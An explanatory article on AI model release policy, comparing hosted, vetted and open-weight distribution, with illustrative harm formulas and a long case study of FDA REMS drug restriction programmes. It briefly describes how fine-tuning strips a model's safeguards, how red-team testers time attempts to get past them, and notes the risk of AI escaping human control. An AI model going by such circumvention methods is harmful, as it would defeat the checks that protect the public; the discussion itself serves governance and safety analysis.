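# Restricted distribution versus open sale as a way of controlling the risks of capable AI

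## Who may use a model and who runs it

A company that has trained a capable artificial intelligence (AI) model has to decide how other people can use it. It can keep the model on its own computers and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It can also publish the model as a set of files that anyone can download and run. In intermediate arrangements, the company checks who is asking before giving them access. The choice matters because a model that is good at finding flaws in software helps intruders as well as defenders, and because nobody can recall a published file.

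Restricted distribution means supplying a model only to recipients who meet set conditions, only as a service that the developer runs, or both. Open sale means supplying a copy to anyone who wants one, to keep and run themselves. A free download counts as open sale because the price does not change who ends up holding the model.

Other hazardous products raise the same choice. The US drug regulator sets conditions on prescribing, dispensing or using certain risky drugs, under programmes called Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS). Many governments license the buyers of dangerous chemicals and the laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. Waymo itself runs the driverless taxis in which it carries the public.

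### Weights, hosted access and downloads

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, at great expense, and they then hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without permission by loading them onto suitable computer chips and feeding in text. They can also change how the model behaves, at little cost, by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat the weights as the part of a model that matters most for governance. A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer has few means of enforcing it. Meta's licence ruled out military use of its models, yet Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes.

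With hosted access, or developer-operated deployment, the developer runs the model on its own machines and the user never receives the weights. A person types into an app or a web page, or a programmer's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data, and the developer's machines return the answer. A user-held copy runs outside the developer's control, whether on a laptop or on rented machines in a data centre.

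An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Many people call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes that label as inaccurate for most of them. Their developers usually withhold the training data or code, so outsiders can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The term "closed" is even less precise. On the report's scale of release options, it covers both Google's Flamingo, which nobody outside the company could use, and GPT-5, which users can fine-tune through OpenAI's API.

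A developer can release the weights of a closed model later, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it cannot reverse such a release.

### Two questions inside "open or closed"

The debate over whether models should be open or closed conflates two decisions. The first is whether anyone may use the model or only people who have passed a check on their identity, employer or purpose, an arrangement called vetted access. The second is who runs the model. A developer can make each decision separately, so there are four possible arrangements.

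| | The developer runs it | The user holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone may use it** | AI: a public chatbot such as ChatGPT. Older case: a robotaxi | AI: an open-weight model such as DeepSeek R1. Older case: a car sold to its driver |
| **Only vetted users** | AI: Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme. Older case: DNA made to order (in part) | AI: the weights of AlphaFold 3. Older cases: drugs under REMS, licensed chemicals and pathogens |

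Almost anyone can use ChatGPT, but OpenAI keeps every copy of the model. Project Glasswing adds a restriction on who may use the model, giving access only to chosen organisations for defensive security work. Applicants for restricted access may have to provide much more than a name and a payment card. Under OpenAI's *Life sciences access* rules, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a clear public benefit, name a person responsible for safety, and limit use to staff with an approved need.

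Developers less often vet people and then give them the weights. Meta released its first Llama model this way in February 2023. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that approved researchers and officials could apply for the weights. Anyone may use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, but the weights go only to non-commercial users who fill in Google's *AlphaFold 3* request form, and Google grants access at its sole discretion.

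The weakness of this arrangement is diversion, in which a controlled product reaches someone outside the permitted group. A researcher with a legitimate copy can pass it on, and the developer may never learn of it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls gated downloads unreliable for that reason, though she still considers the gate a barrier worth having. She cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its maker, Stability AI, released it with hosted access only. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that many "gated" downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, require only a username and an email address, which would stop hardly anyone with bad intentions.

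A model can also move between cells. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to API users, and finally to everyone by publishing the weights online.

Three of the four cells count as restricted distribution, and comparisons with other industries tend to go wrong by treating them as alike. A patient who meets the conditions of a REMS programme may take the drug home, and a licensed laboratory stores the pathogen itself. Experience with drugs, chemicals and pathogens is therefore mainly evidence about whether vetting keeps the wrong people out and how much leaks past the checks. A robotaxi passenger passes almost no check and never controls the vehicle, so the robotaxi record is evidence about what a maker gains by running its product itself, and very little evidence about vetting.

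DNA synthesis is a borderline case. Companies that print DNA to order keep the machine and screen the orders, which is why *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses them as a parallel for hosted AI, but they also send the DNA to the customer.

The two decisions can also substitute for each other. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts AI tools for biology into four levels of risk and sets separate access rules for the hosted version and the full model. At the lowest level, anyone may have either.

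| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | The same, with a reason for access | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| High | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason for access |

Users of a hosted tool therefore go through one step less vetting, which lets in researchers at poorer or newer institutions who would struggle to prove their standing. The size of that reduction is based on interviews and a workshop with experts, not on data about misuse.

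### From staged release to tiered access

The current discussion goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, so it released the model in stages. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a version with 124 million weights came out immediately, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion after nine months. In the meantime, four outside research groups studied the model. OpenAI gave its partners a copy under a legal agreement, a secure interface to the larger versions, or both, so both kinds of vetted access were already in use.

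OpenAI saw little sign of misuse over those months, which is weak evidence that the delay helped. Students at Brown University had published a similar model before the staged release was complete, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that they could not observe what skilled state-backed groups were doing.

In 2020, OpenAI switched to an API for GPT-3. It gave three reasons: revenue, the cost and difficulty of running so large a model, and the greater ease of responding to misuse. Since then, there have been both commercial and safety reasons to restrict access this way, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which motive drives the decision.

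Shevlane named this practice structured access. He argues that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building their own version. On this account, the release of GPT-2 was not structured access, because OpenAI only chose which files to disclose and when.

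Shevlane thinks disclosing part of a model works badly because no amount of technical information allows only the good uses. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not generate replies or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. Shevlane considers structured access possible on users' own machines, for instance with encrypted weights or licence keys that expire, but calls it an uphill struggle.

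Solaiman's 2023 release gradient replaced the choice between open and closed with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. It has been influential, but a single line from closed to open obscures the difference between vetting users and running the model. Solaiman recognises this difference in her text, which places the choice between gated and public access above the choice between hosting, an API and a download.

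Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguished what a developer makes available from what people can actually use, which depends on resources, technical usability and how well the system serves their needs. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, costing about $200,000. A simple chat window lets people with no technical skill, including malicious ones, use a closed model. So "anyone" in the table above means anyone the developer permits, and the number of people who can make use of that permission varies a great deal. The cost of hardware offers limited protection because users can rent the machines, and Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and repost the result for everyone else.

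The proposals of 2026 mostly sort models into tiers. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators, and not developers, to assign each system to one of three:

- AI for learning, with deliberately modest capability and open weights;
- AI for exploration, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises;
- frontier AI, for vetted organisations only, with no public download.

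They score a system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its purpose and demonstrated safety, then assign it the highest tier that any one score indicates. They also express the principle as a formula, X ≤ B(C, A, D, S), where X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloading by anyone. The ceiling B never rises as capability C, autonomy A or domain stakes D increase, and never falls as the safety score S improves.

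Toh and Jain do not estimate B, and X has the same defect as the gradient. A chatbot open to all and a download for approved laboratories both fall somewhere between 0 and 1, and the formula gives no way to tell which is broader.

Tse and colleagues approach the problem from an open-weight perspective, since Z.ai, which co-wrote their framework, publishes its weights. For models of medium risk, they recommend staged release, vetted access or hosting while the developer studies whether to publish the weights. They would also match precautions to marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. Toh and Jain admit that some developers will publish powerful weights regardless of the rules. Much then depends on the open-weight lag, the number of months between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it.

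### What the developer keeps

A developer that runs the model itself keeps five powers that it would give up by handing over the weights. It can:

- refuse a person an account, or refuse a single request from someone it has admitted;
- watch what users ask for and look for patterns of abuse;
- limit how many requests a user sends, which features they reach and what they build on top;
- repair the model, its filters or its rules for all users at once;
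- withdraw an account, a feature or the whole model.

OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 show several of these together. Shevlane describes some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), some as forbidden (spam), and some as needing case-by-case approval (writing social media posts). The company could enforce the rules because it could see the traffic and block offenders, and it could change them whenever it learned something new. Shevlane's shorter essay, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. Hosting gives a company a chance to learn what those effects are before it makes decisions it can't reverse.

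The safeguards that stop a model from helping with harm include trained refusals, filters on requests and account bans. A downloaded copy keeps only the refusals, and fine-tuning can remove them. The host of a model can recall it, meaning withdraw or repair it after release, by changing it on its own machines. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a better version, but each person with the old one decides whether to switch.

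These powers help only if the developer uses them, and they have limits. Researchers have removed a hosted model's protections through its fine-tuning API, although Toh and Jain point out that the provider can detect this and shut it down. Users can also train an imitation on a model's answers, though quotas on requests reduce this risk. Monitoring for abuse requires reading, or at least scanning, what customers type, which is a concern for anyone with confidential data.

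The same powers also let a company decide who gets a technology that many people want. Shevlane answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that open release spreads power less than its supporters suppose. A person who downloads a model can use it as they like but has no say over how others use it. He is right about that, and outside rule-making would make the host more accountable, but users would still depend on the host. A hospital or foreign government with its own copy can keep using it when a supplier changes its terms or closes their account, and no access rule gives a hosted user quite the same assurance.

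## A simple calculation of the harm that restriction avoids

Vetting users and hosting a model reduce harm only when they stop attackers who would have done more damage with a free copy. A short formula shows how much the reduction in harm depends on each part of the arrangement. The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates, and they describe one kind of misuse, such as breaking into companies' computers to demand a ransom.

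### The formula

Six quantities go into it:

- a, the number of attackers per month who want to use the model, each making one attempt;
- Δp, the amount by which the model raises an attacker's chance of success over the best free alternative;
- L, the average loss from a successful attack;
- g, the share of attackers who get past the gate, meaning the checks on who may use the model;
- d, the share of their misuse that the developer stops in time;
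- τ, the open-weight lag in months.

Open sale adds a·Δp·L of harm a month. Vetted access to a model that the developer runs adds a·g·(1−d)·Δp·L. The difference between them, over the months that restriction lasts, is:

Harm avoided = a·Δp·L·[1 − g(1−d)]·τ

Suppose that 20 attackers a month want the model, that having it raises each attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, that each success costs $5 million, and that an equivalent open model arrives after five months. Open sale then adds an expected 20 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $2 million, of harm a month, which comes to $10 million over the five months. If 30% of attackers get access despite the restriction and the developer stops 60% of their misuse, 12% of the harm remains, so restriction avoids $8.8 million. If 90% get access and the developer stops 10% of their misuse, 81% remains, and restriction avoids $1.9 million.

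Vetting lowers g. Hosting raises d, which is close to zero once users hold their own copies. We can therefore use the formula to compare the four arrangements of access.

| Arrangement | g | d | Harm avoided in five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone may download it | 1 | 0 | None |
| Anyone may use it, the developer runs it | 1 | 0.6 | $6 million |
| Vetted users hold copies | 0.3 | 0 | $7 million |
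| Vetted users, the developer runs it | 0.3 | 0.6 | $8.8 million |

Monitoring alone avoids $6 million of harm, but adding it to a vetted programme avoids only another $1.8 million, because vetting has already removed most of the misuse that monitoring would catch. Vetted copies avoid nearly as much harm as vetted hosting, but only if nobody leaks them. If someone posts the weights online after two months, restriction ends and the harm avoided falls from $7 million to $2.8 million.

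Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiplied much the same quantities to estimate the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. They calculated an attack's chance of success from the chances of its individual steps, all of which have to work. An attack with three steps that succeed 50%, 50% and 20% of the time works 5% of the time overall. If an AI model raises only the last figure to 28%, the overall chance rises to 7%, the two-point gain assumed above. A model can therefore make attacks substantially more likely to succeed by helping only with the step attackers find hardest.

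For seven of the nine kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses compared with a world with little or no AI. They call these results illustrative. For ransomware, some of the human experts' estimates of the increase were more than ten times those of experts simulated by a language model.

### The break-even point

Legitimate users also lose some benefit, b, each month under restriction. Restriction is worthwhile when b is less than a·Δp·L·[1 − g(1−d)]. In the example, the strict programme breaks even when b is $1.76 million and the leaky one when b is $0.38 million.

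The lag τ does not appear in that condition, so a longer lag increases a restriction's net gain or loss but cannot turn one into the other. The lag does affect whether a restriction is worthwhile if the programme has a set-up cost. Suppose that vetting and monitoring cost $3 million to build and legitimate users lose $1 million a month. The strict programme gains a net $0.76 million a month and needs almost four months to repay the set-up cost, so it would make an overall loss if an open equivalent arrived after three. The leaky programme makes a net loss every month, so it would never repay the set-up cost.

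### Marginal risk

The term Δp expresses the idea of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, apply it to deliberate misuse, comparing open models with closed ones or with existing technology such as web search. A model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little if an encyclopaedia has the same description. They set out six steps for assessing it:

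1. Name the threat, and who would carry it out with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six had not established an increase in risk, but this does not show that the risks were small.

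In one of their two examples, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers had long used other tools for this and defenders could use AI too. In the other, sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged it considerable. Open image models let people with no expertise make such pictures of a chosen person, many of the models run on a phone or laptop, and there were already victims. They assessed the risk from software flaws in early 2024, before the development of the models that Anthropic would reserve for chosen defenders under Project Glasswing.

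Kapoor and colleagues also allow open release to be compared with restricted release, and they warn against assuming that a closed model is safe. The bracketed term in the formula, 1 − g(1−d), makes that comparison. If nearly every attacker can get an account and the developer rarely notices misuse, publishing the weights adds little harm even when the model is dangerous.

For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, the increase over free alternatives looked small. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions, and DeepSeek and Kimi models that anyone could already download scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b. Test scores do not show how often attackers would succeed, and few people have measured that. Tse and colleagues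 find that most evaluations do not systematically compare a new model with the alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the added risk of open-weight models as unclear.

This uncertainty is large enough that restriction may or may not be justified. If the gain in the example could plausibly be anything from half a point to five points, open sale adds between $0.5 million and $5 million of harm a month.

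### From web search to competitors' models

Since 2024, developers have increasingly used marginal risk to decide how strict their own safeguards should be. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

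Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went further in version 3.0, which took effect in February. The company had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did, but it now argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A later version adds some checks on this reasoning. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve any decision in which marginal risk plays a major role.

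The main objection is that small increases add up. Suppose that five developers release models one after another, and each release raises attackers' chance of success by one percentage point. With 20 attackers and losses of $5 million per successful attack, each release adds $1 million a month in expected damage, which its developer might consider tolerable. After the fifth release, expected damage is $5 million a month higher than before the first. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to developers measuring risk against existing AI models instead of the world before those models, often without specifying which baseline they mean. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as a slippery slope.

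The formula has this weakness too, because Δp is the gain over the best free alternative. That is the right comparison for a developer deciding about one release, since it measures what the decision would change, but a government deciding how much AI risk to accept overall needs to know the cumulative risk instead.

Even for a single release, the comparison can understate the harm. Williams and colleagues point out that a rival's model is a full substitute only if attackers know about it, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. A freely available model may be of little use to most attackers if it is obscure and hard to run.

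### The value of waiting

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible choices, such as whether to build on wild land, and showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own if more information is expected. Economists call this quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restate the argument with two periods, which makes it easy to apply to model weights.

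Suppose that publishing now brings a net benefit of $2 million in the first period. In the second period, the published weights have an 80% chance of bringing a net benefit of $10 million and a 20% chance of doing net harm of $30 million. The second period is worth $2 million on average, so publishing now is worth $4 million. Waiting and then publishing regardless is worth only $2 million, because it gives up the first period's benefit.

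But if the developer finds out in the meantime whether the weights are harmful, it can publish them only if they are not. Waiting is then worth 80% of $10 million, or $8 million, which is twice the value of publishing now. Learning adds $6 million because the developer no longer runs a 20% chance of losing $30 million.

Even though publishing is irreversible, publishing now would be the better choice in this example if the first-period benefit were more than $6 million. Hosting reduces the benefit lost by waiting, because users get much of it while the developer decides whether to publish.

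The result also depends on how the developer learns. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives whether or not the irreversible step is taken from information that only the step produces. Biologists can study wild plants without anyone building on the land, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If only the irreversible step provides information, the case for taking at least some of it is stronger. A developer can learn much from hosted use and from its own attempts to remove a model's safeguards. It may learn less about what thousands of outsiders would do with the weights, and the closest it can come to testing that is to release the weights of a smaller model.

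Waiting to release a model has little value if nobody uses the time to study it, or if the study finishes after another developer has published an equivalent model. An eight-month study is no help if the equivalent appears after five months. *Policy Approaches*, a review of US options by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), similarly says that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

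Delay can also do permanent damage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes that a policy can cause irreversible losses as well as prevent them. A business that builds its systems around a hosted model may find it expensive to switch when an open one appears. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that keeping the best models closed would make everyone depend on a few firms, and that the evidence of added catastrophic risk is too thin to justify this. The dependence is a real harm, and it belongs in b. Thin evidence is a weaker argument against waiting, because waiting is most useful when a developer is unsure and can soon find out more.

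### What the formula leaves out

Williams and colleagues expect accidental harms, such as those from bad health advice, to grow with the number of people exposed. A popular hosted chatbot could therefore cause more of them than a downloadable model that few people run, even with no attacker involved. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) acknowledges that the risk of an AI system escaping human control has no baseline, because that risk does not exist without AI.

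An estimate of the average loss L can miss rare catastrophes. If one successful attack in 10,000 cost $50 billion, it would add $5 million to the average and double every result above. At the example's rate of 0.4 extra successes a month, such an attack would occur about once every 2,000 years, so a few months or years without one would be almost no evidence of how likely it is. For the worst kinds of misuse, the case for restriction therefore depends more on judgement about what is possible than on counting incidents.

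Defenders also benefit from access, and their benefit can be as large as the harm. Suppose that 400 attackers are active each month, most of whom have no interest in the new model. If open release helped defenders fix enough flaws to lower each attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it would save $2 million a month and cancel the harm in the example. Vetted access for defenders provides part of this benefit, but it misses small organisations that never apply or cannot prove who they are.

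The formula also holds the number of attackers and their persistence fixed, although attackers adapt. Murray and colleagues found that AI could increase the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, as well as the chance of success. Repeated attempts make a check less effective. An attacker with a 30% chance of passing on each try has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries. That alone reduces the harm avoided by the strict programme from $8.8 million to $7.4 million.

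*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) accounts better for persistence by measuring how many hours of effort it takes to get past safeguards. Testers try to get harmful answers from a hosted model, and the developer records how long they take, adding time for each account it would have banned. The developer then compares these times with estimates of how long real attackers would keep trying. Because new ways around safeguards spread, the developer has to repeat the tests after launch and tighten access before the estimated risk exceeds its limit.

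## Restricted drugs: what REMS programmes require and achieve

The United States has put checks on some medicines for decades, long enough for researchers to count how often the checks fail. Patients take most of these drugs home, so the record is mainly evidence about g, the share of people who get past a gate, and about the cost of running the gate.

### From the 2007 law to the pharmacy counter

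In September 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because of heart attacks and strokes. RAPS's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development*, a textbook from a professional society for regulatory staff, names Vioxx among the cases that created pressure for tighter control of risky drugs. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an option between allowing a drug and removing it, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The FDA can require a REMS before approval, or later if new evidence of danger appears, when it judges that a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. The manufacturer designs and runs the programme, which the FDA must approve.

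The lightest programmes consist of a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strictest include what the law calls elements to assure safe use. FDA may require these only for an effective drug with a specific serious risk, and generally only if it would otherwise refuse or withdraw approval. FDA's *REMS Logic Model* (2024) lists six, which it can combine:

- doctors who prescribe the drug have special training, experience or certification;
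- pharmacies or clinics that dispense it hold a certificate;
- patients receive it only in certain settings, such as hospitals;
- the pharmacy dispenses it only with proof of safe conditions, such as a laboratory test;
- someone monitors each patient;
- each patient joins a registry.

Each element must address a risk named on the drug's label without unduly burdening patients' access. The manufacturer of a brand-name drug must normally assess the programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year.

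Slatko, an FDA official, explained in *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2015) that these programmes let patients have drugs that FDA might otherwise have to keep off the market. A programme may therefore still be better than a ban, even if it lets through much more harm than its designers hoped.

REMS programmes have become stricter on average as FDA has dropped the ones that only supplied information. Slatko counted about 75 programmes in late 2014, of which 39 had safe-use elements. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* reports that 59 of 63 had them by May 2023.

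### One prescription for isotretinoin

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that other treatments do not, and it causes severe birth defects. Its programme, iPLEDGE, began in 2006 and covers every patient, but its strictest rules apply to those who can become pregnant. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* and *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* describe the steps:

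1. The doctor, the pharmacy, the drug's supplier and the patient all register in one database. The doctor goes through the risks with the patient, using standard material.
2. The patient takes a pregnancy test and uses two forms of contraception for at least a month before treatment, or commits to abstinence.
3. After a further negative test, the doctor records the result in the database and confirms the counselling and the contraception.
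4. The patient separately confirms the contraception, within seven days of the test.
5. The pharmacist asks the system for authorisation and hands over a month's supply only if it approves.

The patient and doctor repeat the test and the confirmations every month, and the patient continues contraception for a month after the last pill. Under the original rules, a patient who missed the first seven-day window had to wait 19 days before trying again. In November 2023, the FDA told the manufacturers to drop that wait and to allow home pregnancy tests once treatment had begun.

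iPLEDGE relies on ordinary pharmacies connected to a central database. Sodium oxybate, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, has a tighter system. The drug is a form of GHB, which people take recreationally and which criminals have used to sedate victims, so its programme has to stop people who want the drug for the wrong reasons. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sends all of its supply of the brands Xyrem and Xywav through one certified central pharmacy. The doctor enrols the patient and sends the prescription there. Pharmacists check the enrolment, look for duplicate prescriptions and dangerous combinations with other sedatives, counsel the patient, and ship the bottles directly to the patient.

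No local pharmacy stocks the drug, so nobody can steal it from one. Every prescription goes through the central pharmacy, so a patient who obtains prescriptions from two doctors appears twice in its records. A single supplier can spot patterns across all its customers, much as the host of an AI model can. But the central pharmacy can't see what happens to the drug after delivery, so it has to infer misuse from signs such as early requests for refills.

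### Pregnancies before and after iPLEDGE

Before iPLEDGE, a programme called SMART relied on doctors to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to show that the patient had met the conditions. Comparing the two programmes therefore comes close to testing whether central verification works better than a doctor's confirmation.

*The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) made that comparison using the California records of Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider. The study followed 8,344 patients who could become pregnant through 9,912 courses of treatment between March 2004 and February 2008, and confirmed each pregnancy from medical charts. The rate fell from 3.11 to 2.67 pregnancies per 1,000 courses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With only 29 pregnancies, the study could detect only a large effect. Its 95%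 confidence interval runs from a 64% reduction in risk to a 61% increase.

National reports show a larger fall. Tkachenko and colleagues (2019) counted pregnancies reported to FDA's database of side effects from 1997 to 2017. According to the Harvard Gazette, the yearly number peaked at 768 in 2006 and settled between 218 and 310 after 2011. These counts don't account for how many people were taking the drug, and the peak came in the year that iPLEDGE began tracking patients, so better counting may explain some of it. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme* reports pregnancy rates of 0.65% of patients in the programme's first year and between 0.3% and 0.5% a year afterwards. That is a real improvement if reporting stayed constant, but wider use of long-acting contraceptives could have produced some of it even without restrictions on the drug.

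Canada offers a rough comparison because its prevention programme is voluntary. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* summarises a study of 59,271 patients in four provinces, which found between 186 and 367 pregnancies during treatment, depending on the definition. Over 102,308 courses, that is 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000, a range that includes the rate Shin and colleagues measured under iPLEDGE. This overlap makes it hard to argue that compulsory monthly checks prevent most of the pregnancies that a voluntary programme would allow. It does not show that iPLEDGE is useless, because the two studies identified pregnancies differently and covered different populations.

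The timing of the pregnancy test helps explain the modest effect. The test can stop a patient who is already pregnant from receiving the drug, but it cannot ensure that a patient uses contraception over the following month. The system relies on the patient's and doctor's word for that. The entries may also be unreliable. *iPLEDGE Weaknesses* (2016), a review of patients' charts, reported enough conflicting data to question whether the system works as intended.

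### Fast-acting fentanyl

The fentanyl programme had a more basic weakness, since it required no proof that patients were already tolerant to opioids. It covered lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver fentanyl, a very strong opioid, through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them for sudden bursts of cancer pain in people who already take opioids around the clock. In anyone without that tolerance, any dose can fatally slow breathing. From March 2012, doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol and certify that they understood the rules.

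*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the programme, obtained through a freedom of information request. In the manufacturers' surveys a year after launch, only 11.6% of prescribers and 7.9% of pharmacists wrongly answered that patients without opioid tolerance could have the drug, but few of the people invited had responded. Insurance claims suggested that doctors often prescribed it to such patients. In the fourth-year assessment, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had no sign of opioid tolerance. A year later, the figure was between 34.6% and 55.4%, depending on the product.

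The manufacturers' monitoring missed this almost entirely. They looked for violations through routine programme reports, helpline calls and the enrolment database. From the second-year assessment onwards, those sources produced no reports of prescriptions to patients without tolerance, and Rollman and colleagues found no record of the programme removing a doctor for inappropriate prescribing. FDA had also weakened the form that doctors and patients signed. After complaints that the form restricted clinical judgement, the agency replaced the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant" with one saying that the doctor understood what tolerance meant, which a doctor could sign honestly and still prescribe to a patient without tolerance.

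*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl Prescribing* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) used a different design and found more benefit. It examined 99,601 prescriptions from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the US insurance programme for older and disabled people, and compared prescribing after the programme's launch with a projection of the earlier trend. Before launch, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by about 22% of its previous level at launch and kept falling by about 2% a month. Total prescribing dropped by 27% but began to rise again after about a year.

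The two studies are compatible, because Fleischman and colleagues measured a change and Rollman and colleagues measured how much misuse remained. They also defined tolerance differently, so the move from 30% to 51% does not show that prescribing got worse. The manufacturers' analysis required a sufficient supply of opioids immediately before the fentanyl prescription, while Fleischman and colleagues accepted a high enough average dose over any of several periods of up to 90 days. The programme probably reduced dangerous prescribing but left a great deal of it. It did not noticeably change the share of prescriptions for patients without cancer, which was 72% over the period.

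In a later review, the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, blamed the programme's reliance on educating doctors, a slow method that drug companies' marketing can undo. Manufacturers ran the programme, and they earned more when more patients received the drugs. In the most serious case, a jury in 2019 convicted the founder and other executives of Insys, the maker of the fentanyl spray Subsys, of conspiring to bribe doctors to prescribe it.

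FDA proposed stricter rules in 2019, including documentation of patients' opioid tolerance and a patient registry. By the time the manufacturers announced in August 2024 that they would stop production, FDA (2024) counted fewer than 150 remaining patients. The agency had not asked for the withdrawal. In May 2026, Pharma Now's *TIRF Manufacturers Discontinue All Products as REMS Obligations Remain Fully Active* (2026) reported that the programme still applied to every company that had kept its approval, even though the products had been discontinued.

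### How many programmes met their goals

The broadest assessment, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2013), dates from the early years of REMS. It examined FDA's reviews of 49 programmes and recorded whether FDA staff thought each was meeting all its goals.

| Strictest requirement | Met all goals | Did not | FDA could not tell | No finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
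| Safe-use elements | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Communication plan | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Leaflet for patients | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All programmes | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

FDA could not or did not judge more than half of the programmes in the first row, which critics often quote as a success rate of one in 19. Many goals also concerned awareness. In 14 of the 21 programmes that fell short, reviewers found problems with what patients knew about the risks, but this does not show that patients came to harm. Conversely, in the fentanyl surveys most doctors knew the rule, yet many patients without tolerance received the drug anyway, so knowledge is a poor guide to whether a restriction works, even though it is easy to measure.

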